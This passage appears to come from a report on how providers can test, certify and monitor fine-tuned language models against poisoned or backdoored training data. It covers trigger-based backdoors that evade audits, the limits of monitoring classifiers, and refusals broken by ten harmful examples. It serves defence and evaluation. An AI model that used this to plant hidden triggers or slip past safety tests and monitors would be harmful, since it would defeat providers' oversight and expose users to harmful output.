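The prompts must all be different. Asking the 440 questions in SORRY-Bench seven times gives more than 3,000 answers, but the result applies only to those 440 questions. A perfect score on 3,000 prompts puts the harm rate below 0.1% only if the judge detects every harmful answer. If the judge detects 65% of them, the limit rises to 0.15%, and if it detects 6%, the limit rises to 1.7%.

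The result covers only prompts of the kind tested. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If one prompt in a million contains that phrase, a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of including it. More intensive audits have the same difficulty. Draganov and colleagues found that audits sometimes detected a planted behaviour but did worse when the behaviour had a trigger.

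A passing test result also applies only to the model tested. Given the variation that Fraser and colleagues measured, the provider has to test each new model at the temperature the customer will use. Intermediate versions need their own tests. OpenAI saves usable models from the last three epochs, and Microsoft lets customers deploy the model from a paused job only after a safety evaluation.

A provider needs many training runs to make a promise about the recipe itself. If 59 runs all pass, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar runs would fail. Customers who retrain until a model passes raise the chance that an unsafe model passes by luck. If each unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, 14 independent attempts give about an even chance that at least one will pass. A provider should therefore count failed attempts and make the test harder after each one.

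Testing the fine-tuned model catches damage from any source, including a dishonest customer, as long as the damage appears on the test prompts. It also detects safety loss caused by harmless examples, which screening the data would miss. A customer who only wants to know whether the current model is safe on a given test learns nothing more from knowing what share of bad data a model can tolerate. That number would be useful earlier, when the customer is deciding how much effort to put into cleaning the data.

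### A certificate

A provider could train models on separate shards of the data and answer by a vote among them. It could then certify that a limited number of corrupted examples would not change an answer, even if those examples plant an unknown trigger. This is the most expensive method tested so far, and no provider described above offers it.

Screening the data first could reduce the number of models needed. To withstand 1,000 planted examples in a file of 100,000, even a unanimous vote needs 2,001 models, each trained on about 50 examples. A screen that catches 99% of the planted examples leaves ten on average. If it misses each one independently, it leaves no more than 15 about 95% of the time. A unanimous vote among 31 models, each trained on about 3,200 examples, withstands 15 planted examples. Each answer would then take the computation of 31 models instead of 2,001, and each model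 would have far more data to learn from.

The proof would cover any 15 additions that got past the screen, but the claim that only 15 got through would still depend on the catch rate, which an attacker may be able to lower. The screen would also have to judge each example separately. If it kept the best tenth of the file, one planted example could push out a clean one, and removing the clean one would count as a second change to the training data.

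Such a certificate applies whether the corrupted examples come from honest errors or an outside attacker, as long as there are no more of them than the stated count. It suits tool calls better than free text. The ensemble still needs an ordinary safety test.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

After release, the provider can monitor the model's answers and withdraw the model if they become harmful. This is the first stage at which the provider has to receive a secret trigger, because nobody can use the backdoor without sending it. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* (April 2026 version) describes automated classifiers that may check both prompts and answers. AWS looks for recurring violations, may ask the customer to explain them, and may suspend access. No person reads the prompts or answers, and the hosting service does not store them.

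OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misalignment among the company's safeguards. Google Cloud offers filters that run separately from the model, so fine-tuning should not weaken them, but Google warns that they may miss some harmful content.

Rare harmful answers are hard to distinguish from false alarms. Suppose a model answers a million prompts a day and one answer in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 90 harmful answers and about 1,000 harmless ones. This gives a provider a reason to wait for a pattern before acting, as AWS does. A provider that acts after 20 correct detections will have let through about 22 harmful answers, or 40 if the classifier catches only half.

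Storing data lets AWS review more of it. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from several companies. According to the November 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's models for up to 30 days, though some customers are exempt until the end of the year. People may review the prompts and answers that a classifier flags. The page also makes customers responsible for what they put in and what the model generates.

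Monitoring applies to all sources of corruption, but it limits harm instead of preventing it. A provider can promise how quickly it will investigate and withdraw a model, but only for models it hosts, since it cannot recall weights that a customer has downloaded.

### Customers who control the whole dataset

A promise that a model can tolerate a certain share of corrupted data does not protect against a customer who wants a harmful model, because that customer decides how much of the data is corrupted. A certificate that covers k changes to the data does not help either, because the customer can choose every example in the file.

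Removing bad examples could still leave this customer with a harmful dataset. If someone uploads 1,000 openly harmful examples and a screen deletes 99% of them, the remaining dataset is ten harmful examples and no clean ones. In experiments, fine-tuning on ten such examples broke a model's refusals, and Stanford HAI put the cost of doing this through OpenAI's service at $0.20. Rejecting the whole file, as Microsoft does, is safer than training on what is left.

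The provider can still test a dishonest customer's model, filter its answers and end access. A passing test is weaker evidence than it would be for an honest company, though, because the customer knows any trigger. Li and colleagues found in their survey that defences used at one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, which is a further reason to check at more than one stage.

### What a defensible guarantee could say

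A provider could combine these measures in a guarantee such as the following, in which the model, recipe and test are invented:

> We will fine-tune model M, version 3, with recipe R on your file of 50,000 to 100,000 customer-support conversations. If at most 50 of them are openly harmful examples of the kinds in our published collection, we expect at least 95% of such runs to pass test T. A model passes if it gives at most 130 harmful answers to 3,000 new prompts, which puts its harm rate on such prompts below 5% with 95% confidence. We base this expectation on 59 trial runs at each of 0, 10, 25 and 50 harmful examples, all of which passed. We will also test your own model, and you will not pay if it fails. We promise nothing about wrong advice, hidden triggers or examples chosen to defeat our checks.

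The trial runs would have to use files of the same kind and size range. The provider tests several counts because harm does not always rise with the number of bad examples. It also has to state the file size, because the damage does not always depend on the count alone. Draganov and colleagues found that the share of planted examples mattered more than the count when the examples were meant to instill a liking for a person, country or religion. In that case, 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

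A shorter promise, that a model is "safe up to 5% bad data", does not specify the model or recipe, what counts as bad data, or how safety is measured. It also covers files of any size. In a file of 1,000 examples, 5% is 50 examples, but in a file of 100,000 it is 5,000, a hundred times as many as the trial runs covered. The promise is also false for at least one model and recipe, since five harmful examples in a set of 100 broke a Llama model.

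Customers would find it much harder to check that they meet the condition in the longer guarantee. To be 95% confident that a file of 100,000 examples has no more than 50 harmful ones, someone would have to read about 5,700 chosen at random and find none harmful. That would take 95 hours at a minute each. Ruling out a harmful share of 5% takes only 59 examples, but it is very weak evidence that the model will be safe. The guarantee includes the provider's test of the finished model because that test does not depend on this check.

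The guarantee would also expire, because OpenAI lets customers use a fine-tuned model only until it retires the base model. A replacement would need new trial runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which researchers first showed the effect of ten harmful examples, was due to shut down in October 2026 along with its fine-tuned versions.

The provider documentation described here has no curve showing how any current model's harm rate changes with the number or share of corrupted examples. The closest published result from a provider is OpenAI's 2025 study of GPT-4o, which measured emergent misalignment rather than the loss of refusals. Measuring a curve at the four counts in the example guarantee would take 236 training runs for each combination of model and recipe. The provider could reuse the curve for every customer with similar data, whereas otherwise each customer would have to pay for the same runs.
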